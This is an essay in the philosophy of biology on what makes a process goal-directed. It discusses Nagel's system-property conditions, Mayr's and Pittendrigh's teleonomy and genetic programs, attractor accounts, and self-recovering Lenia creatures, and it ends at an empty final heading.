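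Nagel's example was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the proportion of water begins to rise, and the rates of removal and release both change until the blood is back near 90 percent. If it sweats, the rates change in the opposite direction. The process is plastic because the blood can return to 90 percent from above or below, and persistent because the two organs counteract the effects of drinking and sweating. The rates are independent because no law of nature connects them. The laws of physics would allow the kidneys to remove water quickly while the muscles released hardly any, which would dehydrate the animal.

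In 1961 Nagel introduced independence as a routine precaution against describing one variable twice under two names. He also needed it for the harder task of excluding systems that are not goal-directed, because plasticity and persistence alone would admit far too many of them.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from every side, so its behavior is plastic. It also returns after every push, so its behavior seems persistent. Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence are present in "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium, and that a concept covering all of them would be superfluous. Bedau adds that such a concept would give broken systems the wrong goals. A faulty thermostat that kept a room steadily at 40 degrees would have 40 degrees as its goal.

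Kodaj thinks that persistence already excludes the marble. The philosopher Justin Garson had argued that a marble adjusts its path when it meets obstacles. Kodaj replies that if we glue small barriers to the inside of the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind one of them, whereas a rat would climb over or find a way around. Similarly, he says that electric forces do not find their way around an insulator. Nothing can block gravity, but this means it never overcomes an obstacle either, so it is persistent only in an empty sense.

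This difference separates marbles from rats, but it is less clear that it separates marbles from everything Nagel wanted to include. All persistent systems fail under some disturbances. The marble recovers from pushes but cannot get around barriers. Similarly, a mammal's blood recovers from the effects of drinking and sweating but not from the loss of both kidneys, and a thermostat stops working if its wire is cut. If a system can be persistent despite failing against whole classes of disturbance, the marble might be persistent too, over a rather narrow range.

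Nagel relied on independence to exclude the marble. At a small horizontal distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, a marble of mass *m* experiences a force of about

*F* = −*mgx*/*R*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the minus sign means that the force points back toward the bottom. Doubling the distance doubles the force. A marble 2 centimeters from the bottom cannot, at that moment, experience the force that belongs to 1 centimeter. The disturbance and the response are therefore not independent, and the marble fails the test. The shivering animal passes because a heat loss of 8 can occur with a production of 5.

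### Which variables have to be independent?

Okasha calls the independence requirement somewhat obscure. Bedau finds the idea of two independent variables clear enough, but thinks Nagel left it unclear which variables must be independent. Bedau considers the possible answers and tests most of them on pendulums, which return to rest much as the marble does and which nobody thinks are goal-directed.

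On the simplest reading, any two variables that govern the system satisfy Nagel's condition if neither determines the other. This excludes an ideal pendulum but almost no real ones. Suppose the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the air temperature. Gravity and temperature both affect the swing, and neither determines the other, so this pendulum meets the condition. So does a pendulum hung from a drifting balloon, where changes in air pressure alter its height and therefore, very slightly, the pull of gravity. A marble in a bowl also meets it if the bowl floats on a pond where waves rock it, or if the marble is made of something that melts.

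Temperature and air pressure do not help to bring the bob back, so perhaps only the forces that restore the goal state should count, and there should be at least two of them. Blood meets this requirement because it has the kidneys and the muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also meets it, through gravity and magnetism, and adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. A defender of Nagel might then require the restoring forces to be coordinated, which excludes the magnetic pendulum but also the blood. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water in the blood, and are no better coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet.

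Another suggestion, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal path from disturbance to response must not be simple and direct. Bedau gives a counterexample in which one elaborate pendulum hangs from the bob of another in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers its electromagnet, and the length of its rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The system has no goal, even though its causal path is very indirect.

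These examples show that extra complexity is not enough. They are less damaging to the reading that best fits Nagel's purpose, which requires the disturbance to be independent of the response. All of the simpler pendulums fail that test, for the same reason as the marble. The problem with this reading is that it excludes too much.

### Would a perfect controller fail the test?

Woodfield pointed out that when a system controls its state well, the disturbance and the response are not independent. If an animal's heat production matched its heat loss perfectly and instantly, production would be 8 whenever loss was 8, and the combination of 8 and 5 would never occur. Anyone who knew one value could work out the other, as with the marble. An animal that responds slowly comes closer to meeting the independence condition, because for a minute or so after the wind rises its loss is 8 while its production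 is still 5. But it would be absurd if a sluggish animal counted as goal-directed and a perfect one did not.

Nagel answered in 1977 that the condition concerns what the laws of nature require, regardless of how the system is put together. His example was the Watt governor, a device on steam engines with two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed while the governor is connected, but if it is disconnected, any speed can go with any spread, because no known law links the two. The perfect animal also meets the condition, because the match between its loss and production comes from its own organization. If a surgeon cut the nerves that make its muscles shiver, a loss of 8 could again go with a production of 5.

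Bedau replies that you can take a bowl apart too. If you shatter it or slice off its sides, a marble that moves away from the center no longer rolls back. The bowl is part of the system's structure, so here too the balance between disturbance and response depends on how the system's parts are put together.

We can change the bowl without breaking it. In the formula above, the force depends on *R*, the radius of the bowl, as well as on the distance. A shallower bowl, with a larger radius, gives a weaker force at the same distance. So the laws of mechanics do not fix the force from the distance until we specify the bowl, just as they do not fix the spread of the arms until we specify how the governor is connected. This comparison avoids a difficulty with shattering the bowl. One might answer that a broken bowl supplies no restoring force at all, whereas the engine and the arms both still exist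 after the governor is disconnected. Bedau's objection therefore seems right, and Nagel's reply counts the perfect controller as goal-directed only by counting the marble as well. A steam engine and a mammal do differ from a resting marble in having to use energy to stay as they are, but Nagel's three conditions do not include this requirement.

### Laws of nature and laws we know

Nagel's answer to Woodfield depends on separating laws of nature from regularities that hold only in systems with a special structure. In healthy mammals, the kidneys remove more water when the blood contains too much, and a physiologist might well call this a law. If it counted as one for Nagel's purposes, the blood would fail the independence condition. Nagel defended the distinction against critics. It has some support in physics, since no basic law mentions kidneys, but this support is weakened by the fact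 that no basic law mentions bowls either.

Nagel's independence condition concerns only the few variables in the analysis, and heat loss alone does not determine how much heat the animal will produce. This is compatible with deterministic laws, under which a complete molecular description of the animal and its surroundings would determine its heat production.

Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel required only that no *known* law connect the variables, and that Nagel took this as an honest admission about the state of science. Whether a system counts as goal-directed can therefore change as knowledge grows, a consequence Nagel had already considered in 1961. Before Newton, people thought that stones fell and smoke rose to reach their natural places. People stopped calling these motions goal-directed when they understood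 the physics better. Nagel thought it at least an open question whether today's distinction between systems with goals and systems without them "invariably has an identifiable objective basis".

If independence is relative to known laws, then a marble in a bowl could have been goal-directed in 1500 and no longer goal-directed by 1700, although marbles had not changed. If it is relative to the actual laws, whether or not anyone knows them, then the marble never had a goal and people in 1500 who thought it did were mistaken. The second reading keeps goal-directedness a property of the system, which suits the name Nagel gave his view. But it also means that we might be making similar mistakes now, and a future discovery could show that the blood or the falcon is not goal-directed. Nagel seems to have accepted the first reading, perhaps because he cared less about exactly which systems count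 as goal-directed than about what kind of explanation is needed for those that do and those that don't.

### Does biology need its own kind of explanation?

Nagel concluded that teleological language does not set biology fundamentally apart from physics. He argued, among other things, that physicists could use such language too. They can state much of classical mechanics as extremal principles, which identify a system's actual path as the one on which some quantity is, for example, smaller than on neighboring paths. In optics, light traveling between two points can seem to choose the quickest route. Nobody infers that light has a goal, because the same results follow from laws that describe the motion step by step. Physicists also study when a mechanical system is stable, and Nagel thought their reasoning resembled what biologists say about persistence as a goal.

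Explaining a goal-directed process is then like explaining any other causal process. To explain why an animal stays in heat balance, a physiologist describes how its nerves and muscles are organized, adds the relevant laws and the drop in temperature, and derives the result. "The animal shivers in order to keep its heat in balance" emphasizes the effect of shivering, while "without shivering, the animal would lose its heat balance in the cold" emphasizes a condition for that effect. Nagel did not think this made biology reducible to physics, since a science can have its own laws while using the same logic of explanation. But he was willing to see biologists give up teleological words, which he regarded as remnants of anthropomorphic thinking.

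In the second Dewey Lecture Nagel extended the account to functions. Saying that chlorophyll has the function of enabling plants to perform photosynthesis means that it enables them to do so during a certain period and in a certain environment, and that this supports a goal of the plant. The philosopher Michael Ruse had objected to an earlier version of this idea that if long hair on dogs harbors fleas, and dogs are directed toward survival, Nagel would have to call harboring fleas a function of the hair. Nagel answered that he would do so only if the fleas helped the dog survive, for instance by giving it some immunity to disease. He conceded that his account might still admit too many functions, since every effect that supports some goal would seem to count. Suppes thinks Nagel was too pessimistic, because scientists narrow the effects they consider as a science develops, just as mechanics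 leaves out most of the history of the objects it studies.

Patrick Suppes, a former student of Nagel's at Columbia, agreed with Nagel's main conclusion. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Suppes (1980) points out that the system-property view does not contradict the program view. A program may well keep the blood at 90 percent water, but we can tell that the process is goal-directed without examining the program.

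Bedau is much more critical. He thinks that the success of cybernetics in explaining how controlled systems work has misled people into expecting it to explain what a goal is, and that what the marble lacks is value to anyone or anything, not complexity. Even if he is right, much of Nagel's conclusion about biology still holds, because the pendulums do not show that explaining how a mammal regulates its blood takes anything beyond ordinary causes. They show that systems without goals can also meet Nagel's three conditions, which puts in doubt whether describing the causes of this regulation is enough to say that it has a goal.

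In 2012, Suppes criticized Nagel mainly for leaving out probability. Many explanations in biology are statistical, and have been since the work of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson around 1900. Nagel's definition requires a compensating change whenever a disturbance falls within the limits, so an animal that responded to 95 cold spells out of 100 would not meet it. Requiring compensation only in most cases would fix this, but then we have to decide how many failures to allow, and a system that compensates half the time will be hard to classify.

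Suppes also expected biological ideas of purpose to spread through physics and engineering as thoroughly as physics had spread through biology. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers have developed a rich mathematics for finding the best way to reach a given end, including linear programming and control theory. He expected robots, built mostly from nonbiological materials, to work on clearly teleological principles.

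## Teleonomy in Pittendrigh and Mayr

Ernest Nagel was willing to see biologists give up the language of purpose, but many biologists found that they could not do without it. They also did not want to be mistaken for vitalists. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh, who studied daily rhythms in animals, suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead of "teleological". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word three years later and narrowed its meaning. In his mature definition, a process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program. Mayr's definition therefore includes an explanation of why a system tends toward an end, which Pittendrigh had wanted the word to leave open.

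### A word for describing ends

Pittendrigh made his suggestion in passing, in a chapter on adaptation. Biologists used "adaptation" in several senses, such as the fit between an organism and its environment, or a feature that helps an animal get food or escape. Pittendrigh found in all of them an "aura of design, purpose or end-directedness" that had made the subject disreputable. He thought biologists could now describe ends openly again, and Nahas lists his three reasons: biologists had stopped thinking of evolution as a process of perfecting, they understood natural selection better, and engineers had built machines that seek ends. Pittendrigh later wrote to Mayr that the 1943 feedback paper had strongly influenced him.

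Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to rule out the idea that an end is an efficient cause, one that brings its effect about. A biologist can say, for example, that a fish's swim bladder keeps the fish from sinking or rising without implying that the need for buoyancy produced the bladder. Pittendrigh called the mistaken idea "Aristotelian teleology", which was unfair, because Aristotle distinguished final from efficient causes. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, remarks that Aristotle's own biology would count as teleonomic in Pittendrigh's sense.

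Pittendrigh applied the term "teleonomic" to biological organization as such. He held that to call living things organized is to call them adapted, and that anything organized must be organized for some end. This is also true of an army or a room, and living things differ only in that their ends are survival and reproduction. He added that organization is improbable, so its origin needs explaining. Physical systems tend toward disorder, yet a great deal of information has accumulated in the genotype, an organism's inherited set of genes. He explained this by natural selection. But an observer can see that a feature helps an animal catch food without knowing that history.

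Pittendrigh's account is much broader than the feedback account because it covers even a tidy room, which neither behaves nor corrects errors. Nahas objects that Pittendrigh assumes the link between organization and ends without explaining it. The link needs explaining because the atoms in a salt crystal are highly ordered, but not for anything. Pittendrigh could answer that a crystal is orderly without being organized. But then "organized" already means "arranged for an end", and the claim that organized things have ends tells us nothing new.

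### An earlier coinage

Pittendrigh believed that he had invented the word "teleonomic", but Hennig points out that Floyd Allport, an American psychologist who studied personality, had used it in a very similar way in 1937. Allport worried that explaining a man's kind acts by his trait of kindness seemed to identify a cause inside him, when as far as anyone knew, the trait was only a convenient way of predicting more kind acts. He proposed to describe what the man is habitually trying to do, without treating his purpose as a force behind his behavior. Such descriptions might eventually suggest a law of how this particular man behaves, which gives a reason for the ending "-nomic", from the Greek for "law". Allport had studied at Harvard under the purposive behaviorists Holt and Perry. Nahas finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew Allport's work.

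Hennig considers Allport's version better worked out than Pittendrigh's, and defends separating description from explanation, as both men wanted. Biologists must recognize that something is end-directed before they can ask whether natural selection explains it. If their description does not depend on any particular explanation, they can keep it when the explanation turns out to be wrong.

A purely descriptive account of teleonomy has the drawback of excluding very little. As Hennig also notes, even "falling over" describes an event by a state it has not yet reached, so by this standard one can describe a falling stone teleonomically. Hennig accepts this and instead distinguishes ends that can describe an act from ends that can at best explain it. Someone who swings an axe may be chopping wood and making firewood, and an onlooker can see both. If she wants the firewood for a fire, she is not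 yet making the fire, so that end helps explain what she is doing but does not describe it. This distinction separates description from explanation well enough, but it does not distinguish chopping wood from a stone's fall.

Other biologists gave the word different meanings. In 1966, the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams used it to name a science that would study adaptation by asking what traits are for. Jacques Monod, in *Chance and Necessity*, used it for a property of all living things, which he described as objects with a project. The project was to pass on the information characteristic of their species, and any structure or activity that served it was teleonomic, including motionless parts of the body. Mayr complained that Monod's usage made teleonomy the same as adaptation. He could have made the same complaint about Pittendrigh's, but according to Nahas, he wrongly believed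 that he and Pittendrigh agreed.

### Mayr's program

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause. The proximate causes of a bird's migration are the events in its body and surroundings that trigger it. The ultimate causes are in the evolutionary past that gave the species its physiology. Mayr placed teleonomy among the proximate causes, so explaining a teleonomic process means explaining how an organism works now.

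Mayr revised this essay and a longer one from 1974 for a book in 1988, and *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) reproduces long extracts from both. Mayr wrote that a bird starting its migration and an insect selecting its host plant act purposefully because they have programs for doing so. The main program is the DNA of the fertilized egg, which directs the development of the nervous system, the sense organs and the hormones. He called the result "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". He used the word "individual" broadly enough to include a programmed computer, and even a pair of breeding birds whose actions fit together as if they followed a single program.

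In 1961 Mayr restricted "teleonomic" to systems that operate on the basis of a program. By 1974 he preferred to apply the term to processes and behavior, because a system can be at rest. A torpedo in storage could be fired at a ship, just as a poison could kill someone, but neither is on its way to a goal. Mayr suggested that such things have functional properties but are not, strictly speaking, goal-directed.

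Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021) quotes two further requirements from Mayr, that a program is material and that it exists before the process begins. Whatever sends a bird south is therefore already in the bird when it leaves, and no future event has to act on the present. Mayr also wrote that the end point is "foreseen in the program". It might be a body structure, a physiological function, a place to reach, or an act such as mating that completes a sequence of behavior. This account can also explain failure, because a bird that dies in a storm before reaching its winter home still had the program that was taking it there.

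Mayr contrasted teleonomic processes with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end state by natural law alone. A teleomatic process stops when it has used up its potential, as when a red-hot piece of iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings, or when it meets an obstacle, as when a rock dropped into a well hits the bottom. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) added that philosophers had confused goals with mere end points. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but that is not its goal, whereas a fertilized egg has the adult as its goal from the start.

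Mayr noted that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested the word "finious" for natural processes that, like the rainstorm, tend toward a final state. But Peirce separated these processes from goal-directed ones much less sharply than Mayr did. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, explains that for Peirce a final cause is a general type of result, which different chains of ordinary causes can bring about. The molecules of a gas collide differently every time it spreads through a container, yet the gas always ends up evenly spread, and only statistical laws explain why. Peirce hesitated to call this strictly teleological, but on Hulswit's reading he considered it weakly teleological. Cooling iron would then differ from a migrating bird in degree, whereas Mayr's criterion makes them different in kind, provided that we can tell a program from the other conditions that exist before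 a process starts.

Mayr also divided programs into closed and open ones. In a closed program, the DNA contains complete instructions. He thought most instinctive behavior in insects worked this way. An open program can take in further information during the animal's life, through learning or conditioning, and controls most behavior in higher animals. This let him count learned behavior as teleonomic.

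Mayr did not consider evolution teleonomic. Natural selection produces better programs but does not follow one, because it favors whatever succeeds at the time and has no future goal. Francisco Ayala, another evolutionary biologist, had suggested that evolution is teleological in the limited sense of being directed toward DNA that improves a population's reproductive fitness, but Mayr replied that a trend is not a goal. He also excluded adaptation, because calling a trait adapted is a judgment, made after the fact, that it has helped its owners survive. On his account, a turtle's swim ashore to lay her eggs is teleonomic, but the evolution of that behavior is not.

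### A definition that ignores origins

The philosopher David Hull described Mayr's definition as historical, which Mayr thought misleading. Mayr answered that to classify a process as teleonomic, one needs to know only that a program exists and is responsible for the goal-directedness. He called it "quite immaterial" to the classification whether the program came from gradual selection, from learning, or from one lucky "macromutation", a single large genetic change of the kind that the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt had thought possible.

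On the same page he wrote that each program is the result of natural selection, which constantly adjusts it according to the value of the end point it achieves. These statements are compatible if this one describes how organisms generally got their programs and is not part of the definition. The distinction matters in unusual cases, such as when a chance mutation makes a moth fly to a new kind of plant to lay her eggs. By Mayr's definition, her first such flight is already teleonomic, even though selection has not yet been able to favor it. In selection-based theories of function, by contrast, a trait's history determines its function.

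Ignoring history makes it harder to say which result a program "foresees". Many insects die soon after they lay their eggs, and their DNA contributes to both events. We would like to say that laying eggs is the goal and that death merely follows. Selection offers a reason, since the insects' ancestors left descendants by laying eggs and not by dying afterward. But Mayr cannot use this reason if the program's history is irrelevant to how we analyze the process. He could say that the DNA contains instructions for laying eggs and none for dying, but he would then need some way other than history to tell an instruction from a side effect, because DNA does not mark which of its effects are end points.

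### Does a program do better than a thermostat?

Mayr credited Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with seeing that goal-directed behavior is active and aims at something, but he thought they had emphasized the wrong part of the mechanism, because feedback neither starts the behavior nor sets the goal. The person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires a torpedo chooses its target and when to fire. In an organism, according to Mayr, the program starts the behavior and sets the goal. Feedback devices only help to carry out the program, for instance by correcting an embryo's development when something disturbs it.

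Mayr is right that a feedback loop alone does not determine a goal, since the same thermostat can hold a house at 18 degrees or at 22. The setting determines the goal, and it appears to be a program by Mayr's own definition, because the dial's position is a material thing that exists before the furnace comes on and leads the house toward a particular temperature. In 1974 Mayr accepted much simpler examples, including a clock built to strike the hour and the weight inside a loaded die, because he wanted a definition that did not separate organisms from machines. If a loaded die has a program, a thermostat surely does. The contrast between programs and feedback is then a contrast between two parts of the thermostat, the setting and the loop.

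The householder and the naval officer are relevant only to the question of how the setting got there, and Mayr had said that origins do not matter. If a moth's flight is no less teleonomic when a lucky mutation supplied her program, it is unclear why a thermostat's behavior should be less teleonomic because a householder set it. Mayr might have answered that the thermostat's goal came from outside it, but so did the bird's program, which natural selection supplied. Nahas similarly argues that the genetic program is like the thermostat and evolution is like the person who set it, so the program cannot be the original source of the organism's purposes. This counts against Mayr if a goal must originate in the system that pursues it, which he assumed in discussing the torpedo but never argued for.

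The loaded die also makes it hard to say what counts as a program. Gravity brings the die to rest, and the weight makes it likely to land on a particular number. If the weight is a program, the shape of a bowl that brings a marble to the bottom might be one too, at least if a potter made the bowl to do that. We could exclude natural hollows because nobody arranged them, but then whether something is a program would again depend on its origin. We could also require a program to be in a code, but that would exclude the die as well as the bowl.

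In 1992 Mayr dropped the die as an example of teleonomy and called human artifacts "only analogs", since truly teleonomic activities require a program. Vitale finds this paradoxical, because Mayr had taken the word "program" from computing and, in the same essay, claimed a strict equivalence between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists. If the equivalence is strict, a computer running a program can hardly be a mere analog. Mayr could have avoided this problem by excluding dice but still counting computers as teleonomic. That would have restored the idea of coded instructions, but it would also have meant that some machines have goals in exactly the same sense as organisms.

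### Nagel's objections

Nagel criticized the program view in his 1977 lectures, and *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* reports three main objections. One is that people recognize goal-directed processes without inspecting a program. Mayr could reply that science often finds a hidden basis for a familiar distinction, as chemists did when they discovered what water is made of. But he wrote that we infer a program from its bearer's behavior. If so, we must be able to recognize goal-directed behavior before we infer a program, and the program is a hypothesis about what causes that behavior.

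Nagel also denied that control by a program is enough to make a process goal-directed. His example was the knee-jerk reflex, in which a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. The kick follows from inherited wiring, but it is not persistent in Nagel's sense. If a doctor holds the leg down, the reflex does not produce another movement to raise the foot. Mayr had a possible answer in his claim that a teleonomic program always controls a more or less complex process that has to allow for disturbances. This requirement might exclude the kick, but it is very close to requiring persistence.

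Read literally, Mayr's definition excludes Nagel's example of the reflex in another way. It applies only to a process that owes *its goal-directedness* to a program, so a programmed process that is not goal-directed does not qualify. But this reading leaves goal-directedness undefined, so Mayr would have explained what makes goal-directed processes possible in organisms without saying which processes are goal-directed.

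Nagel's remaining objection was that the difference between open and closed programs is clear enough as an idea but hard, perhaps impossible, to apply. A behavior that every member of a species shows may seem to come entirely from DNA, yet depend on some ordinary experience that all of them have had. Biologists would have to raise animals without that experience to find out, and could never be sure that they had removed every relevant experience. The objection has little effect on Mayr's main definition, which covers both kinds of program.

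A more serious worry, which Nagel shared, is that the line between teleonomic and teleomatic processes is unclear. Hennig develops this worry using Mayr's remark that outside forces or conditions regulate teleomatic processes. The genes that regulate a bone's growth are inside the organism, but not in any clear sense inside the process of growth. So growth, too, seems to be regulated from outside, which would make it both teleonomic and teleomatic. Mayr could avoid this by stipulating that "outside" means outside the organism. He could not say that only teleomatic processes follow natural laws, since he agreed that everything that happens when an organism carries out a program follows them too, so the distinction depends entirely on whether a program is present.

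In a 1992 response to philosophers, Mayr accused them of ignoring biology and treating teleology as a single phenomenon. He wanted them to distinguish between a purpose for the whole universe, the adaptedness of organisms, programmed behavior, and processes that simply follow natural law. These distinctions are useful even to someone who rejects his definition, because a person can believe that turtles have goals without believing that evolution or the universe has any.

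### What became of the genetic program

Hennig mainly objects that Mayr defeated the purpose of Pittendrigh's word. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to describe a process as end-directed without committing to an explanation, and Mayr made one explanation part of the meaning. Under Mayr's definition, if biologists discovered that there are no genetic programs, they would have to stop calling migration teleonomic, although birds would still fly south every autumn. Hennig also doubts that different causes of goal-directedness amount to different kinds of it. A natural heart and an artificial one have the same function, though they acquired it in different ways.

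Biologists and historians have come to doubt the idea of a genetic program. Its early supporters made strong claims for it. Mayr quoted with approval the biologist Max Delbrück, who compared DNA to Aristotle's "unmoved mover" because it gives rise to form and development without itself being changed. François Jacob, who worked with Monod on how cells control their genes, was more careful. Vitale points out that Jacob described the program as a model borrowed from computers and compared the genetic material of an egg to a computer's magnetic tape. Jacob also noted that people can change a computer's program at will, whereas an organism's experience does not rewrite its DNA.

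Nahas recounts that David Nanney contrasted two views of the information in DNA at a meeting in 1956. DNA might be a "master molecule" that stores instructions and also runs the cell, or it might be a store of information that the whole cell uses. Monod and Jacob helped to make the first view dominant when they wrote of a program in the genome that included the means of its own execution. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller later identified an ambiguity in this view, which was that genes were supposed to be both the controllers and what they controlled.

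Research on development has also made it harder to regard DNA as the sole control on development. For example, methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, can silence a gene. Vitale describes evidence that which genes are active depends partly on signals from the rest of the cell, neighboring cells and the environment. He goes too far when he calls this work revolutionary with respect to natural selection, because the evidence is about how organisms develop, not why some leave more offspring than others. But it does count against the idea that DNA contains a complete set of instructions that directs everything else. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also observed that biologists often use the word "program" loosely, guided by only vague analogies with computers.

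Mayr's account is compatible with these findings if we define "program" more broadly. His argument about causation requires only that something material exist before the process and lead it toward an end. This could be the whole fertilized egg, including its proteins, membranes and chemical gradients as well as its DNA. In 1992 Mayr himself described "somatic" programs, in the body, along with genetic ones. But if any internal arrangement that reliably produces a result can be a program, then saying that a process follows a program means that it depends on how the system is organized. This is close to Nagel's view and has the same difficulty excluding the marble.

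### Is the word still needed?

Biologists used "teleonomy" most in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 the behavioral scientist Nicholas Thompson wrote that it had not caught on as a name for the study of goal-directed processes. He defined it, he hoped for the last time, as the descriptive study of how processes and structures are organized, independent of any particular way of explaining them. Hennig objects that one can study organization in this sense without mentioning any end, so the definition leaves out the meaning of "telos".

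There is a good case that biologists can now do without the word "teleonomy". Pittendrigh introduced it when many biologists distrusted all teleological explanation. After philosophers developed selection-based theories of function in the 1970s, biologists had less reason to signal that they were avoiding teleology. "Teleology" still has two senses, but readers can usually tell from context which one a writer means. "Teleonomy" had come to stand for a property of organized systems, a branch of science, the project of all living things, and the running of a program. Someone who uses it still has to say which activities count as goal-directed.

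Another disadvantage of Pittendrigh's broad use is that it equates organization with adaptation. In the late 1970s biologists began to argue about how many traits are adaptations and how many are by-products or accidents, and equating organization with adaptation settles much of that argument by definition.

Peter Corning, who has done the most to revive the word "teleonomy", thinks it draws attention to something evolutionary biologists neglect. He and Dick Vane-Wright organized a conference on teleonomy for the Linnean Society of London, titled "Evolution 'on Purpose'". Corning objects to the way Mayr separated proximate from ultimate causes, because it seems to make purposive behavior a product of natural selection and never a cause of it. He argues that animals' goal-directed behavior is among the causes of natural selection, since they survive or die partly because of what they do in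 their surroundings.

Mayr would almost certainly have agreed, as any Darwinian would, that behavior affects survival. When selection favors swallows that migrate well, it acts on differences in how they migrate. The biologist Kevin Laland and his colleagues go further, arguing that organisms change their environments in ways that alter later selection, sometimes after a long delay, and that simpler models attribute the result to selection alone. Biologists call this process "niche construction". How much it matters over long periods is an open empirical question, but biologists can measure how a beaver's dam affects the survival of later beavers without first deciding whether building it was teleonomic.

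## Goals as attractors and guiding fields

If nobody can say exactly what a genetic program is, it may be better not to require one. Some recent accounts return to plasticity and persistence, which observers can check without knowing what is inside a system, and offer a general explanation of why some systems have both. One explanation is based on the mathematics of how systems change, and another on the systems' surroundings.

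### Attractors and basins

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) proposes that a goal is a kind of attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves toward and then stays in unless something disturbs it. The attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

A simple model of a mammal in a cold room has two attractors, at body temperatures of 37 and 10 degrees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the room is at 10 degrees and that the animal's body returns to 37 degrees from any temperature between 30 and 42. That range is the basin of the attractor at 37. Outside it the animal dies and its body cools to 10 degrees, so every other temperature belongs to the basin of the attractor at 10. Two animals that start at 29.9 and 30.1 degrees are almost identical at first, but only the warmer one recovers.

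The model accounts for plasticity because the animal reaches 37 degrees whether it starts at 33 or 40. It accounts for persistence because a chill that lowers the animal's temperature to 34 leaves it inside the basin of attraction, so it warms up again. The two properties are nearly the same in this model, since a disturbance gives the system a new starting point. Heylighen explains negative feedback in the same way. A system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances leave it inside the basin, whether or not it contains a program.

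Heylighen also requires that a goal be an attractor far from equilibrium, which rules out the dead body. The body cools to 10 degrees from any higher temperature, and if someone warms it with a lamp, it cools again afterward. It is therefore as plastic and persistent as the living animal, just like Mayr's cooling iron. But at 10 degrees the body is in thermodynamic equilibrium with the room, so it needs no energy to stay at that temperature, while the living animal constantly loses heat and has to burn food to replace it. Heylighen argues that attractors far from equilibrium tend to arise by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, which then maintain themselves, and he offers such networks as an abstract model of the origin of life. If he is right, goals could have existed before natural selection.

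A candle flame is also far from equilibrium. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) keeps the energy condition but adds requirements that would presumably exclude the flame. The system must also acquire reliable information about its environment, in a way that depends on its history, and use that information to control the processes that keep it going.

Defining a goal by where a system is heading makes failure hard to describe. At 29 degrees the animal may still be shivering as hard as it can, but it has left the basin of 37 and is heading toward 10, which doesn't count as a goal. By this definition, the animal no longer has any goal for its temperature. A torpedo that will run out of fuel short of its target was never in the basin either, although it steers exactly like one that hits. We could leave fuel out of the model, but only because we already know the torpedo's goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in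 *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors and take the standard for error from the organism's need to maintain itself, so they can call a behavior a failure without looking only at where it leads.

### Virtual creatures without energy

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied systems that recover from disturbances but have no energy to use. They used Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton, which simulates a grid of cells that each hold a number between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule makes each cell's number grow or decay depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they glide across the grid.

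Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid from the creatures. Cells near a hidden region leave it out of their averages and give more weight to the cells they can still detect, so the region acts as neither a wall nor an empty space. The researchers placed four kinds of creature in ten environments with different hidden regions, started each creature in 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps.

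Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. Orbium, the best at this, started turning left when a hidden region came within range on its front right, before the region reached its body. Another kind sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape and then moved off in the opposite direction. The third often traveled along the edges of hidden regions, and the fourth died when it met one. Cool and colleagues named the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

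To find out how a creature steers away from danger, Cool and colleagues put a small hidden patch at each point of its body in turn. A patch on the right flank made the creature turn left, and one on the left flank made it turn right. The patches that caused the sharpest turns were next to those that killed the creature, and sharp turns happened only during recoveries that badly distorted its shape. The attractor is the creature's shape, whatever direction it faces, so the creature can recover its shape but end up with a new heading. Cool and colleagues suggest that keeping this shape may be the creature's goal. Steering away from danger is then a by-product of recovery, and they acknowledge that the same kind of recovery could have turned a creature toward danger.

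Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's condition excludes these creatures however well they recover. Cool and colleagues quote his reason for the condition, that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". They would prefer to put all systems, including the ball, the creatures and living things, on one scale based on features such as the shape of the basin and the number of ways a system can vary while remaining itself.

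Four hand-picked creatures are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a system can recover and steer without an energy variable. The pattern on the grid really does regain its shape, so it is less convincing to say that a simulated creature only models a goal-directed system than to say that a simulated fire only models a fire. It might be better to restate the condition as requiring upkeep of some kind, with or without energy. A Lenia creature lasts only because new growth keeps replacing what decays, whereas a marble at rest needs no upkeep, so the restated condition would include both the mammal and the creature and still exclude the marble.

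### Fields that guide from outside

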